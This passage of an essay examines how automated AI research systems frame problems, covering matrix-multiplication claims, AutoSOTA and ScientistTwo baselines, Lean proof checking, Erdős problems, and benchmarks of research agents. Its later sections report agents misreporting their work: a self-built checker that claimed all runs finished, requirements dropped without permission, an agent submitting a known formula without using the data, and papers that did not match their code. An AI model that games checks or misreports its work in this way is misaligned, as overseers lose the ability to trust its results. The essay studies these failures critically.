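DeepMind's claim therefore holds against Strassen's method, which solves the same problem. It would be false as a claim about the fewest multiplications needed to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of ordinary numbers. AlphaEvolve's method also wasn't the fastest in theory for very large matrices. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) notes that Coppersmith and Winograd had brought the exponent below 2.376 by 1990, and that others have since lowered it further.

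Other researchers soon produced similar results. A month after DeepMind's announcement, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. Its method is directly comparable with AlphaEvolve's and more widely usable.

Counting only multiplications is itself a choice. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 252 operations, of which 48 are multiplications and most of the rest are additions and subtractions. The textbook method needs only 112 operations, 64 multiplications and 48 additions, and the standard form of Strassen's method with the fewest operations needs 214. Fewer multiplications help when the entries are large blocks, because multiplying two blocks takes far more work than adding them. Even for large blocks, the paper claims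 no measured gain in speed.

### Systems that try to beat published papers

Some automated researchers try to beat a published result. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits a paper's code until one target number improves. The system first reruns the released code and uses the measured score as its baseline, because published figures often differ from what the code produces on another machine. It then runs the old and new versions in the same environment.

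Li and colleagues tried 745 of 2,347 candidate papers with usable code and kept 125 that they could install and run within four hours of GPU time. AutoSOTA improved on the results of 105 of them, taking about five hours for each. The researchers classified 64 of the improvements as changes to the algorithm, which raised the target number by 8.82% on average. They classified the other 41 as changes to settings only, which raised it by 5.67% on average.

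Those 41 cases are later evidence, from machine learning more broadly, that tuning can often improve published methods. If a new paper reports a 5% improvement over one of these methods, an agent might have been able to get the same gain by tuning the old method for an afternoon.

The individual gains mean different things. AutoSOTA raised the output of a program that speeds up text generation from 675 to 765 tokens (word fragments) per second, a gain of 13.4%. Most of this came from removing a bug in the released code. The fix helps people who use that code, but the result compares the method with a broken copy of itself.

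AutoSOTA modified a program that plans delivery routes, reducing its excess over the best known cost from 0.914% to 0.444%, a 51.4% improvement, but running time rose from 3.7 to 103 seconds. Part of the change was to try 128 rotated and mirrored versions of each map instead of eight, and the original program could also have tried 128. A fair test would give the original program 103 seconds too.

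AutoSOTA did not always follow its own baseline rule when reporting results. On a stock-price forecasting paper, the published error was 17.411, the rerun gave 17.127, and AutoSOTA reached 14.096. The reported 19% gain is relative to the published error, but the gain over the rerun is 17.7%.

ScientistTwo, the Google system, uses both kinds of baseline. It reruns the published method on a small slice of the data, and an idea must beat that rerun before it gets a full test. On the full benchmark, the idea must beat the originally published result, which protects against a bad rerun. In one task, recognising images unlike those a classifier was trained on, the published method had an error rate of 3.76%, the rerun 4.17% and ScientistTwo's method 2.17%. The improvement is 48% over the rerun but 42% over the published figure. By the other main measure, the area under the curve, the improvement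 is 0.3%.

ScientistTwo does less to improve the published method than the new methods it compares with it. It tests up to eight ideas per paper and can send each one back for two rounds of engineering. In the overview by Nam and colleagues, the step that reruns the baseline has no critic and no refinement. The sample audit they print reran only the new method.

ScientistTwo improved on 86 of its 107 papers. Across those 86, the average gain was 25.2% but the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains pull up the average. Counting each of the 21 failures as zero would lower the average to about 20%.

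Nam and colleagues compare that 25.2% with an average of 7.5% for AutoSOTA, but the two averages cover different papers. On 33 papers that both systems improved, ScientistTwo led, 13.9% to 8.5%. On another four, AutoSOTA led, 7.2% to 3.8%. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the systems used different hardware and often different measures on those four, so the figures are not a direct comparison. ScientistTwo also spent two to three days on each paper, at an average cost of $3,765.

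### Fairer comparisons

A fair test of either system would fix the papers, the measure and the computing budget in advance, then give the published method the same budget for tuning. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, does part of this. It ran two open rivals with matched settings and budgets and beat them on six of nine problems. AlphaEvolve is closed, so *CodeEvolve* used its reported results, and matched or beat them on five of nine. The comparison with the open rivals is better evidence, because nobody outside Google knows how much computing AlphaEvolve's results took.

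Equal tuning budgets are now easier to arrange. An agent that can tune a new method for five hours can also tune the old one for five hours, and the remaining performance gap is then a better estimate of what the new idea contributes.

When methods trade speed for accuracy, the comparison has to hold one of them fixed. McGreivy and Hakim also recommend counting the cost of training. A network pays for itself after N simulations, where

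N = (cost of data + cost of training) / (baseline's time − network's time)

and the two times are per simulation, at equal accuracy. Suppose data and training take 100 hours of computing, and the network then needs 0.1 seconds per simulation. Against a solver that takes 100 seconds, the network pays off after about 3,600 simulations. Against a better solver that takes 0.7 seconds, it needs 600,000. The network is seven times faster in the second case, but few projects would run enough simulations to benefit.

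Choosing a strong baseline also takes expertise. McGreivy and Hakim say that even experienced researchers find it hard to predict which numerical method will be fastest on a given equation, and they attribute many weak baselines to machine-learning researchers' lack of such expertise. One remedy is to have the baseline run by someone who wants it to win. Nam and colleagues took this role when they examined five of AutoSOTA's gains. They found that one 16.7% speedup came mainly from cutting a solver's steps from 50 to 10, with no report of how far the answers then violated their constraints.

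Researchers who argue for a baseline can be biased too. Hakim, for example, had published one of the numerical schemes that he and McGreivy compared with the networks. They released their code and wrote to the researchers behind every article they had judged. They received 15 replies, covering 23 articles. Six respondents disagreed with the verdicts, and McGreivy and Hakim changed seven entries in their tables.

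## The success criterion: correct answers to the wrong problem

A result that beats a strong baseline must still meet the success criterion, S, which tests whether the result answers the question. In most sciences, a failure to meet S is hard to distinguish from the effects of noisy data or an unfair comparison. Pure mathematics has no dataset and needs no baseline, and a program can check every step of a proof. If a checked proof leaves the question open, someone asked for a proof of the wrong statement.

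### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians use Lean, a programming language, to write definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms.

An AI system could try to get around the kernel, for instance by proving a theorem that only resembles the right one or by redefining a term so that the statement becomes trivial. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes a tool, Comparator, that blocks these tricks. A person supplies a trusted copy of the statement. Comparator accepts a submission only if it proves that exact statement with the same definitions, uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and passes the kernel again in full from scratch.

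An accepted proof establishes the statement written in Lean. It settles the problem somebody had in mind only if the Lean statement implies the intended one, and Comparator can't check that, because the intended statement exists only in ordinary language or in somebody's head.

The checker greatly reduces what people have to read, from the whole proof to one statement and its definitions, but they may not read even that. In October 2026, OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, 42% of them with complete Lean proofs. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

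### 63 correct proofs and 13 answers

The 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand questions. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. According to Quanta Magazine, he made the list for his own use and put it on a website so that he could reach it from anywhere. It has since become a popular test for AI systems.

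*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on all 700 problems the site then marked as open. Aletheia's verifier, which checks proofs in ordinary language rather than in Lean, passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Human mathematicians found 12 of these too ambiguous to grade and graded the other 200.

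| Outcome | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and already in the literature | 9 | 4.5% |
| Correct, and apparently new | 4 | 2% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, only 13 addressed the problem Erdős had meant. Experts judged that none of the four new answers would make a research paper by itself.

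Some of the other 50 answers missed the intended problem because its statement was faulty. The website or Erdős himself had left something out or copied something wrongly, which made the problem too easy. In Erdős problem 75, the error was in Erdős's own wording, which the site had copied accurately.

Most of the misses instead came from differences in definitions. Bloom's site explains which definitions it uses, but nobody had given Aletheia those explanations, so it often chose a valid meaning that was not the site's. For example, "convolution" can mean either of two standard ways to combine functions f and g. At 6, additive convolution sums f(a)g(b) over pairs with a + b = 6, while Dirichlet convolution sums over pairs with ab = 6.

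A page of definitions in the prompt would probably have prevented many misses of the second kind, but it would not have restored a missing hypothesis. Feng and colleagues write that formal verification "cannot help with any of these difficulties". They are right about faulty statements, but I think the claim is too strong for conventions, because whoever writes a statement in Lean has to pick one kind of convolution, and the system must then use it. Joseph Myers wrote on a forum for Lean users (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026) that formal proofs could help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones, but would do much less to show whether the correct ones had proved anything interesting.

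The team spent longer deciding what Erdős had meant, and whether somebody had already answered him, than checking the proofs. The count of 13 had been substantially higher before that last step. The count of new solutions was at one point nine, and it fell again after outside experts and then the public saw the results.

It would be a mistake to conclude from these totals that most of Bloom's list is faulty. A system that tries every problem will mainly solve the easy ones, and an error often makes a problem easy. Let f be the share of statements with an easy wrong reading, p the chance that the system solves one of those, and q the chance that it solves one of the rest. Then the share of its correct proofs that miss the intended problem is

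fp / (fp + (1 − f)q)

Suppose 8% of problems have an easy wrong reading (f), the system solves that reading 90% of the time (p), and it solves 2% of the other problems (q). These numbers are made up to fit the results. Of 700 problems, 56 have an easy wrong reading and the system solves about 50 of them, along with 13 of the other 644. About four in five of its correct proofs therefore answer the wrong problem, even though 92% of the list is sound. A better system that solved 20% of the sound problems would lower that share to 28% on the same list.

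### Erdős problems 124 and 728

Problem 124 concerns a set of bases, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers 1, d, d², … of these bases, with each power of each base used at most once.

In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave this problem to Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, which found a proof and wrote it in Lean within hours. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who pointed out that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis. Without it the problem follows from a known result, Brown's criterion.

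The criterion applies to a list of whole numbers in increasing order, starting with 1. If no term is more than 1 larger than the sum of all the terms before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of terms from the list. To apply it here, pool the powers of all the bases and consider any term x. The powers of d that are smaller than x are 1, d, …, dᵐ⁻¹, where dᵐ is at least x, and their sum is

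(dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1)

The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the smaller powers of all the bases together sum to at least x − 1, as the criterion requires. This completes the proof.

Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had conjectured a harder version in 1996. It excludes the smallest powers, including every 1, and requires that the bases have no common factor. The smaller powers can then fall short of x − 1 by a fixed amount, so the short argument no longer works. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page in a public library of Lean statements, now lists the two versions as separate theorems and credits the easier one, which Erdős published in 1997, to Alexeev and Aristotle.

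Aristotle had proved the statement as it appeared on the website. Nguyễn (2025) reported the proof on the Lean forum in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, and within an hour the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew Erdős problems should first confirm that the formal statement was correct.

Problem 728 concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, where a! means 1 × 2 × … × a. Erdős wanted to know how far a + b can exceed n when a and b are both larger than some small fixed fraction of n. The wording on the site required only an excess greater than a multiple of log n. Setting b = n meets that requirement easily, because both expressions then equal a! n! and the excess is a, which can be as large as needed.

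Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* notes that the listed version was trivial and repairs it by adding an upper limit, requiring the excess to lie between C log n and C′ log n. This excludes b = n for large n, because a must exceed a fixed fraction of n. Kevin Barreto and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then proved that infinitely many solutions exist for any positive C and any larger C′, and Alexeev used Aristotle to formalize the proof in Lean. The DeepMind page says only that this "appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended". *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a write-up of the Lean proof, thanks eight members of the problem site's forum, including Bloom and Tao, for discussing it.

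A single vague word can cause as much trouble. In Problem 741 the word is "density", roughly the share of whole numbers up to N that belong to a set as N grows. That share may never settle, so mathematicians also use an upper density, the highest level it keeps returning to, and a lower density, the lowest. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, an AI agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the lower-density version remained open.

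### Asking without assuming the answer

A precise statement can still come with a wrong expectation. If people ask a system to prove a false conjecture, the set of candidates C(F) contains no correct answer, so the search can't succeed.

The research organisation Epoch AI avoids this in its benchmark FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, choosing those that seemed hardest and most interesting. A system succeeds if it proves the conjecture or its negation in Lean and the proof passes Comparator. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models, giving each one attempt and $300 per conjecture. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others solved none. Further attempts, costing over $220,000 in all, brought Astra's total to five.

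Two of the five were disproofs. One was of problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of n whole numbers from 1 to N in which no two different selections have the same sum. The first n powers of two form such a set, with N equal to 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that N must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but Astra proved that for any fraction, however small, some set has an N below that fraction of 2ⁿ. A benchmark that accepted only proofs of the conjecture would have recorded a failure on this problem however good the system was.

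Other benchmarks of open problems ask for a specific object, such as a graph with certain properties, because a program can check one easily. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) estimates that 10–40% of its 68 problems have no solution of the required kind. It reports that by 29 October, Epoch's own attempts and outside work, including OpenAI's October release, had solved 17 of the 68.

Even when success means proving or disproving a conjecture, people still have to make some framing decisions. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that any two points at distance 1 have different colours. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so Epoch had to split the problem into three conjectures. Some other problems bundled several questions, and Bloom chose the one closest to the spirit of the original. The benchmark also gives no credit for showing that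 a conjecture would imply a famous open problem, even though mathematicians might regard that result as conclusive.

### The exponent that was supposed to be 2

When the answer is a number, a yes-or-no question can leave out most of the information. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power such that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations for large n. It can't be below 2, since the product has n² entries. By 2024 the best known methods had lowered the upper bound to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes opinions about the value as based on "a sense of how the world should be".

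The true exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the two halves of the proof. On 2 October 2026 OpenAI released a method with exponent 9/4 for complex numbers. Several mathematicians soon proved the same bound in their own ways and extended it to other number systems, and Shpilka (2026) wrote an account of it in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. The proof assumes that a faster method exists and shows that using it repeatedly to compress networks that test whether all the items in a list are different would make those networks smaller than a separate theorem allows.

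An automated researcher asked to prove ω = 2 would never have succeeded. One asked to lower the best known exponent would have done well until October, then kept searching below 9/4 with no sign that a lower exponent was impossible. Asking for the value of ω, with proofs of matching upper and lower bounds, leaves room for an answer nobody expected. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October proofs, so outsiders generally can't tell how neutrally it words its questions.

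The paper has 111 pages, but the Lean statement of this result is short, and Maier read that statement. It allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication, whereas the paper's main theorem also allows division. This matters little for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that avoiding division does not change it over infinite fields, such as the real numbers. Still, the formal proof doesn't cover the paper's full claim. Maier noted on 30 November that nobody outside OpenAI had reported rerunning the check. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) has since rebuilt the Lean proof and passed it through two separate checking programs.

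A success criterion can also lead people to overlook a result they did not ask for. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, relays a New Scientist report that the matrix paper contained a second major result. One of the paper's intermediate steps proves for the first time that circuits of simple logic gates must grow faster than the length of a list to test whether its items are all different. Researchers had sought such a bound since the 1970s. OpenAI had not pointed out the result, and two outside computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, found it while reading the proof.

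### Testing a statement before the search

Trying to prove the negation is a first test that an AI system can run in an afternoon. It catches statements that are false by accident, for example because somebody forgot to exclude small numbers. But statements that are true and too easy also pass, as Problems 124 and 728 would have, so a pass can be falsely reassuring.

Briefly trying to solve the problem as stated covers that gap. If an old problem is solved within hours, its statement is worth rereading, though it may be sound. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems Aletheia solved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard, and Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, a well-known problem from 1962, is surprisingly short.

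Another check is to try trivial cases, such as setting a variable to zero, making a set empty, or making two quantities equal. Setting b = n exposes the fault in problem 728 in one line. The same idea applies to a theorem of the form "every network that does this job is large", which would be vacuously true if no network could do the job. Go Check Yourself ruled this out for the networks in the matrix proof by constructing one that works for every word length. But no special case reveals the fault in problem 124, which requires a theorem to find.

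Somebody who hasn't seen the original can also translate the Lean statement back into plain language for others to compare with the original. This finds slips in the formalisation. It can't find mistakes in the source, because a faithful translation reproduces them, as it would have done with Erdős's 1997 wording of problem 124. Translators can also miss Lean's conventions, such as natural-number subtraction giving 3 − 5 = 0, so a formula that looks ordinary may mean something else.

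Expert review is the only one of these tests that compares the statement with what people wanted to know. Software wrote the Lean statements for 18 of Epoch's 68 conjectures, and Bloom checked each one against the original problem. Few people can do this checking, and they miss problems too. The easy versions of problems 124 and 728 were on Bloom's own site, where specialists could read them. Experts may also share a wrong expectation, as many did about ω.

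### Problems that have stood for decades

Aletheia's record comes from a list that mixed famous problems with forgotten ones. When many people have worked on a precise problem for years, their failed attempts have already tested its statement. If it had an easy proof or a trivial counterexample, someone would probably have found it, and the partial results show that everyone interprets the problem the same way.

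AI systems have now solved several problems of this kind. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly 1 apart can grow only barely faster than n. The model found arrangements where this number grows at least as fast as n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ above zero, and Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014. Bloom had criticised using his site to measure AI progress, partly because its problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. He and Adamczewski nevertheless call the solutions to this problem and two other famous ones a watershed.

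The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which AI proved in November 2026, is an especially well-framed example because it was clear 17 years earlier what a proof would mean. The conjecture concerns degree-d polynomials that take n bits and return a value between 0 and 1. It says that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, then at least one bit has a noticeable influence on it, one that shrinks no faster than a fixed power of 1/d. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that he and Andris Ambainis posed it in 2009 because they had shown that it would limit the advantage of quantum computers. If it were true, then on most inputs, quantum computers could not answer yes-or-no questions by looking up vastly fewer input bits than ordinary computers need.

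Adamczewski and Bloom say that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. Mathematicians spend most of their time on questions less settled than the ones it contains. Daniel Litt, a mathematician whom Adamczewski and Bloom cite, often finds it much harder to work out what a key intermediate result should be than to prove it.

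## Framing choices the AI system makes unasked

Even a carefully specified research frame leaves gaps. The hospital that wanted to predict readmissions fixed a question, a score, a dataset, a baseline and a pass mark. It did not say whether a planned return for chemotherapy counts as a readmission, or whether a patient who dies at home within 30 days is grouped with those who stayed well. Ten yes-or-no choices like these allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different studies that all follow the instructions. The automated researcher has to carry out one of them, and nothing requires it to report the choices it made.

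The choices an AI system makes unasked are the hardest part of the frame for people to see. People can reread their own instructions, but a choice nobody thought of isn't in them. It may also be missing from the finished paper and exist only as a line of code.

### Four tests with coloured shapes

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah looked for such choices in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. On a familiar machine-learning task, a system might do well from memory or pick a benchmark for being popular rather than easy, so they invented a new task. Each item is a row of symbols in four shapes and four colours, and a hidden rule accepts or rejects the row. For example, the rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place.

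In the first test, each system had to choose four of 20 benchmark datasets, which had random names and came in random order. Each dataset was listed with a made-up "best previous score", which was lower for harder datasets. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist-v2 took 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, but only 18% when the researchers removed the previous scores. High previous scores are harder to beat, so choosing those datasets gave the system little advantage in making its own method look good, although the pattern resembles cherry-picking.

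To test for data leakage, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a method without access to those labels could not score much above 80% or 70%. Neither system looked at the test labels. However, The AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs because it used the partial and self-made datasets already described.

For the third test, the researchers defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours. They then corrupted the test labels so that one measure came out lower. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when it gave the lower score. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist-v2 replaced both measures with others, such as training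 loss, in 16 of 40 runs. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system chose measures because they gave better scores.

Luo and colleagues did find selective reporting. Each system tries several versions of an experiment and picks one to develop or report. Good practice is to choose using the training and validation results and to look at the test score only once, at the end. They gave each system sets of five versions, then reversed the test scores so that the version with the best validation results had the worst test score.

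| System | Test scores | Picked the version with the best validation results | Picked the version with the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Original | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory | Reversed | 43.5% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | Original | 82% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | Reversed | 31.5% | 49% |

The developers had given the part of the program that picks the winner access to the test scores, so a user who asked for a held-out test would not have got one, even with faultless instructions.

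Luo and colleagues tested whether the four faults could be detected from the finished papers. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to tell them apart. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, though it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. The researchers had to plant some of the faults by hand, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an old model. A newer one would probably get more out of the logs, but no model can detect a fault from the paper alone if the paper omits the evidence for it.

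### 800 runs on 100 research tasks

Both of those systems ran on models that are well out of date. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, tested eight newer agents, including ones running Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They turned 100 published papers from seven scientific fields into tasks. For each task, they told the agent what researchers already knew and what puzzled them, but withheld the paper's method and results. Thirty of the tasks included a metric to increase. Every agent attempted every task once.

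Another AI agent then checked each run's report, code, logs and data for 45 kinds of failure. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts on a sample of 50 runs (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Several of the common failures correspond to parts of the research frame.

| Part of the frame | What the agent did | Share of the 800 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Ran an experiment that did not test its own hypothesis | 52.5% |
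| Objective | Used a measure that did not reflect the research aim | 68.1% |
| Dataset | Tested a method on its own synthetic output, or took a similar shortcut | 69.0% |
| Success criterion | Set up a test that its hypothesis could not fail | 44.6% |

In one run, an agent hypothesized that work combining three technologies was an emerging field rather than an established one. It would reject this hypothesis only if more than half the papers it collected combined all three. By its own count, about 0.7% did, and the narrow search terms it had chosen made a figure above 50% practically impossible.

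A more troubling case involves a weak baseline. An agent had to find out whether a simple model could forecast the energy a building needs for heating and cooling as well as a neural network could. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower, but the network had barely learned anything. The network explained under 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that more than 60% is typical. When it reviewed its own work, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable". Retraining the network, or adding a forecast that just repeats the last value, would have taken about one line of code. The agent did neither and still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

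Human researchers also use weak baselines, as the fluid-equation papers showed, but they don't usually publish a comparison after writing that it is meaningless. The most common failure Fei and colleagues found, in 82.5% of runs, was this same pattern of noting a serious flaw and leaving it in place.

Giving the agent a score to improve did not prevent such substitutions. In one task, the agent was supposed to learn from examples how to solve a family of equations. The task notes gave sin(πx) as the exact solution of one equation, so the agent submitted that formula without opening the training data. Its error was close to zero, even though it had answered a different question from the one it was given.

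I would treat the 68.1% for wrong measures with some caution. In the example that Fei and colleagues print, the agent studied how small British firms adopt digital technology. It measured the gap in adoption between firms of different sizes, and the judge marked this as a failure because the original paper had measured prediction error. If the task withheld the paper's method, the agent may have had no way of knowing that. Fei and colleagues say they judged the open-ended runs on rigour, not on agreement with the paper, but the judge seems to have mixed the two here. Some of the "wrong" measures were probably reasonable ways to fill a gap in the task.

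### Doing less than the task requires

Agents can also change a part of the frame that people did write down. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions a good follow-up must meet. This gave 15 problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. For each problem, nine agents received the original paper, its code and data, and every condition their work would be graded on. They had no time limit and up to five rounds to improve their work.

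None of the 135 papers they wrote met all the conditions. This overstates how badly they did, because a single missing record was enough to fail a paper, and 128 lacked a required file or record. But 83 papers also missed the scientific targets, and 120 did not follow the required methods.

Lee and colleagues manually read the logs of 64 runs. In 21 of them, the agent had, without permission, replaced required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower aim. In 34, the agent saw that it had not met a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it.

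One agent, running Claude Fable 5, planned to test four families of functions at each of two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that it had finished, and built the checklist from the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs were missing. The agent had changed its success criterion from completing the planned runs to completing the launched ones, and every later check repeated the mistake.

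The two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents had six days to answer the research questions of unpublished papers, show a larger change of this kind. One agent was asked how to build a detector that warns when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. It tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and spent its remaining days on the claim that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original paper's authors, called the step from a few failed attempts to a general impossibility "a huge leap". The other agent set aside 42 hours to explore three methods for controlling a language model's persona, but committed to the first method after five hours.

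Kirgis and colleagues accept part of the blame for the impossibility paper. They told the agent to write a paper and gave it no way to say that it had nothing to report, so a negative result was the easiest way to comply. They found no significant reward hacking, whereas Anthropic did find it in its weak-to-strong agents. If anything, the agents were too quick to drop an attractive claim. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8. The second system, which ran GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated the detector study with similar faults but did at least find real data that had changed. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. They disclose this and have released reviews and logs so that others can check their interpretation.

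### How far agents' choices differ from people's

Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, measured how often an agent makes the same choices as human researchers, whereas the studies above count faults. They took 152 papers selected for talks at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and set three separate tasks for each. The agent had to propose an idea from the paper's references and a broad direction, plan experiments for the human researchers' idea, and write a paper from their findings. Each match with a checklist drawn from the original paper earned one point, and each partial match earned half a point. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent averaged 0.29 for its best idea, 0.36 for the experiment plan and 0.65 for the writing.

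The middle task is the most relevant here, because the agent was given the full human idea and had to choose the rest of the framing itself. The agent scored 0.52 for what the experiments should establish, but only 0.31 for the datasets and other parts of the set-up, 0.36 for the baselines, and 0.33 for the measures and other details of evaluation. It tended to choose popular models and standard measures, while the human researchers more often designed something specific to their question.

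An agent can get a low score without choosing badly, because two good human teams with the same idea would also plan different experiments. Si and colleagues did not measure how much such teams would differ, so it is unclear whether 0.36 is poor. The score does show how much an idea leaves open, even when its problem, motivation and method are written out.

For the first task, Si and colleagues also tried four versions of the research direction, from a broad field down to a narrow topic. The match improved with each narrowing. Some of that improvement is automatic, since a narrower topic contains fewer possible ideas and a guess is more likely to be right.

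The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was more than a year old when the study appeared. Si and colleagues chose it because its training data end before the papers came out. A newer model might have been trained on the answers, so tests of this design will always use models that lag behind the best systems.

### Whether agents know when to ask

An agent that finds a gap in its instructions can ask the person who wrote them instead of guessing. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do this on 300 software and database tasks. In each task, people had removed, made vague or contradicted three to five pieces of information. An agent might have to count the "quick" pit stops in a motor-racing database with no definition of "quick". Agents could question a simulated colleague, which supplied a missing fact only if asked about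 it.

The table gives results for the database tasks, with three attempts at each.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Share of the gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |

On the software tasks, the best model solved about one in ten when it had to ask. The solution rates somewhat understate the agents' judgment, because an agent had to close every gap to solve a task. An agent with an 80% chance of noticing each of four independent gaps would notice them all only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The last column is the fairer measure, and there the GPT models still asked about fewer than a quarter of the gaps.

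Most gaps become visible only once the work is under way, so asking all the questions at the start wouldn't have worked. When Claude could read the task but not look at the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A person who writes the instructions before work begins has much the same difficulty seeing the gaps.

In 45% of the failures in which Claude strayed from what the task required, it stated in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

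All four models have since been superseded. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from May, reports a best result of around 30% for agents that have to ask for missing information, against 80–90% with full information. These are also engineering tasks in which each question has a single right answer, whereas in research the person who set the task may not know the answer.

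### Will better models remove the problem?

One reading is that agents drop requirements and ignore their own reviews because they aren't yet good enough, and that later models will stop doing this.

*Into the Unknown* provides the best evidence for this because all its agents had the same instructions. Besides the scientific conditions, Lee and colleagues checked whether each paper was an honest account of the work behind it. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed, but the failures were very unevenly spread.

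| Model | Papers that passed every honesty check, out of 15 | Papers that did not match their own code, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have scored its own results too leniently. That can't explain the improvement from Claude Opus 5, which met 60% of the individual honesty conditions, to Opus 5.5, which met 90%.

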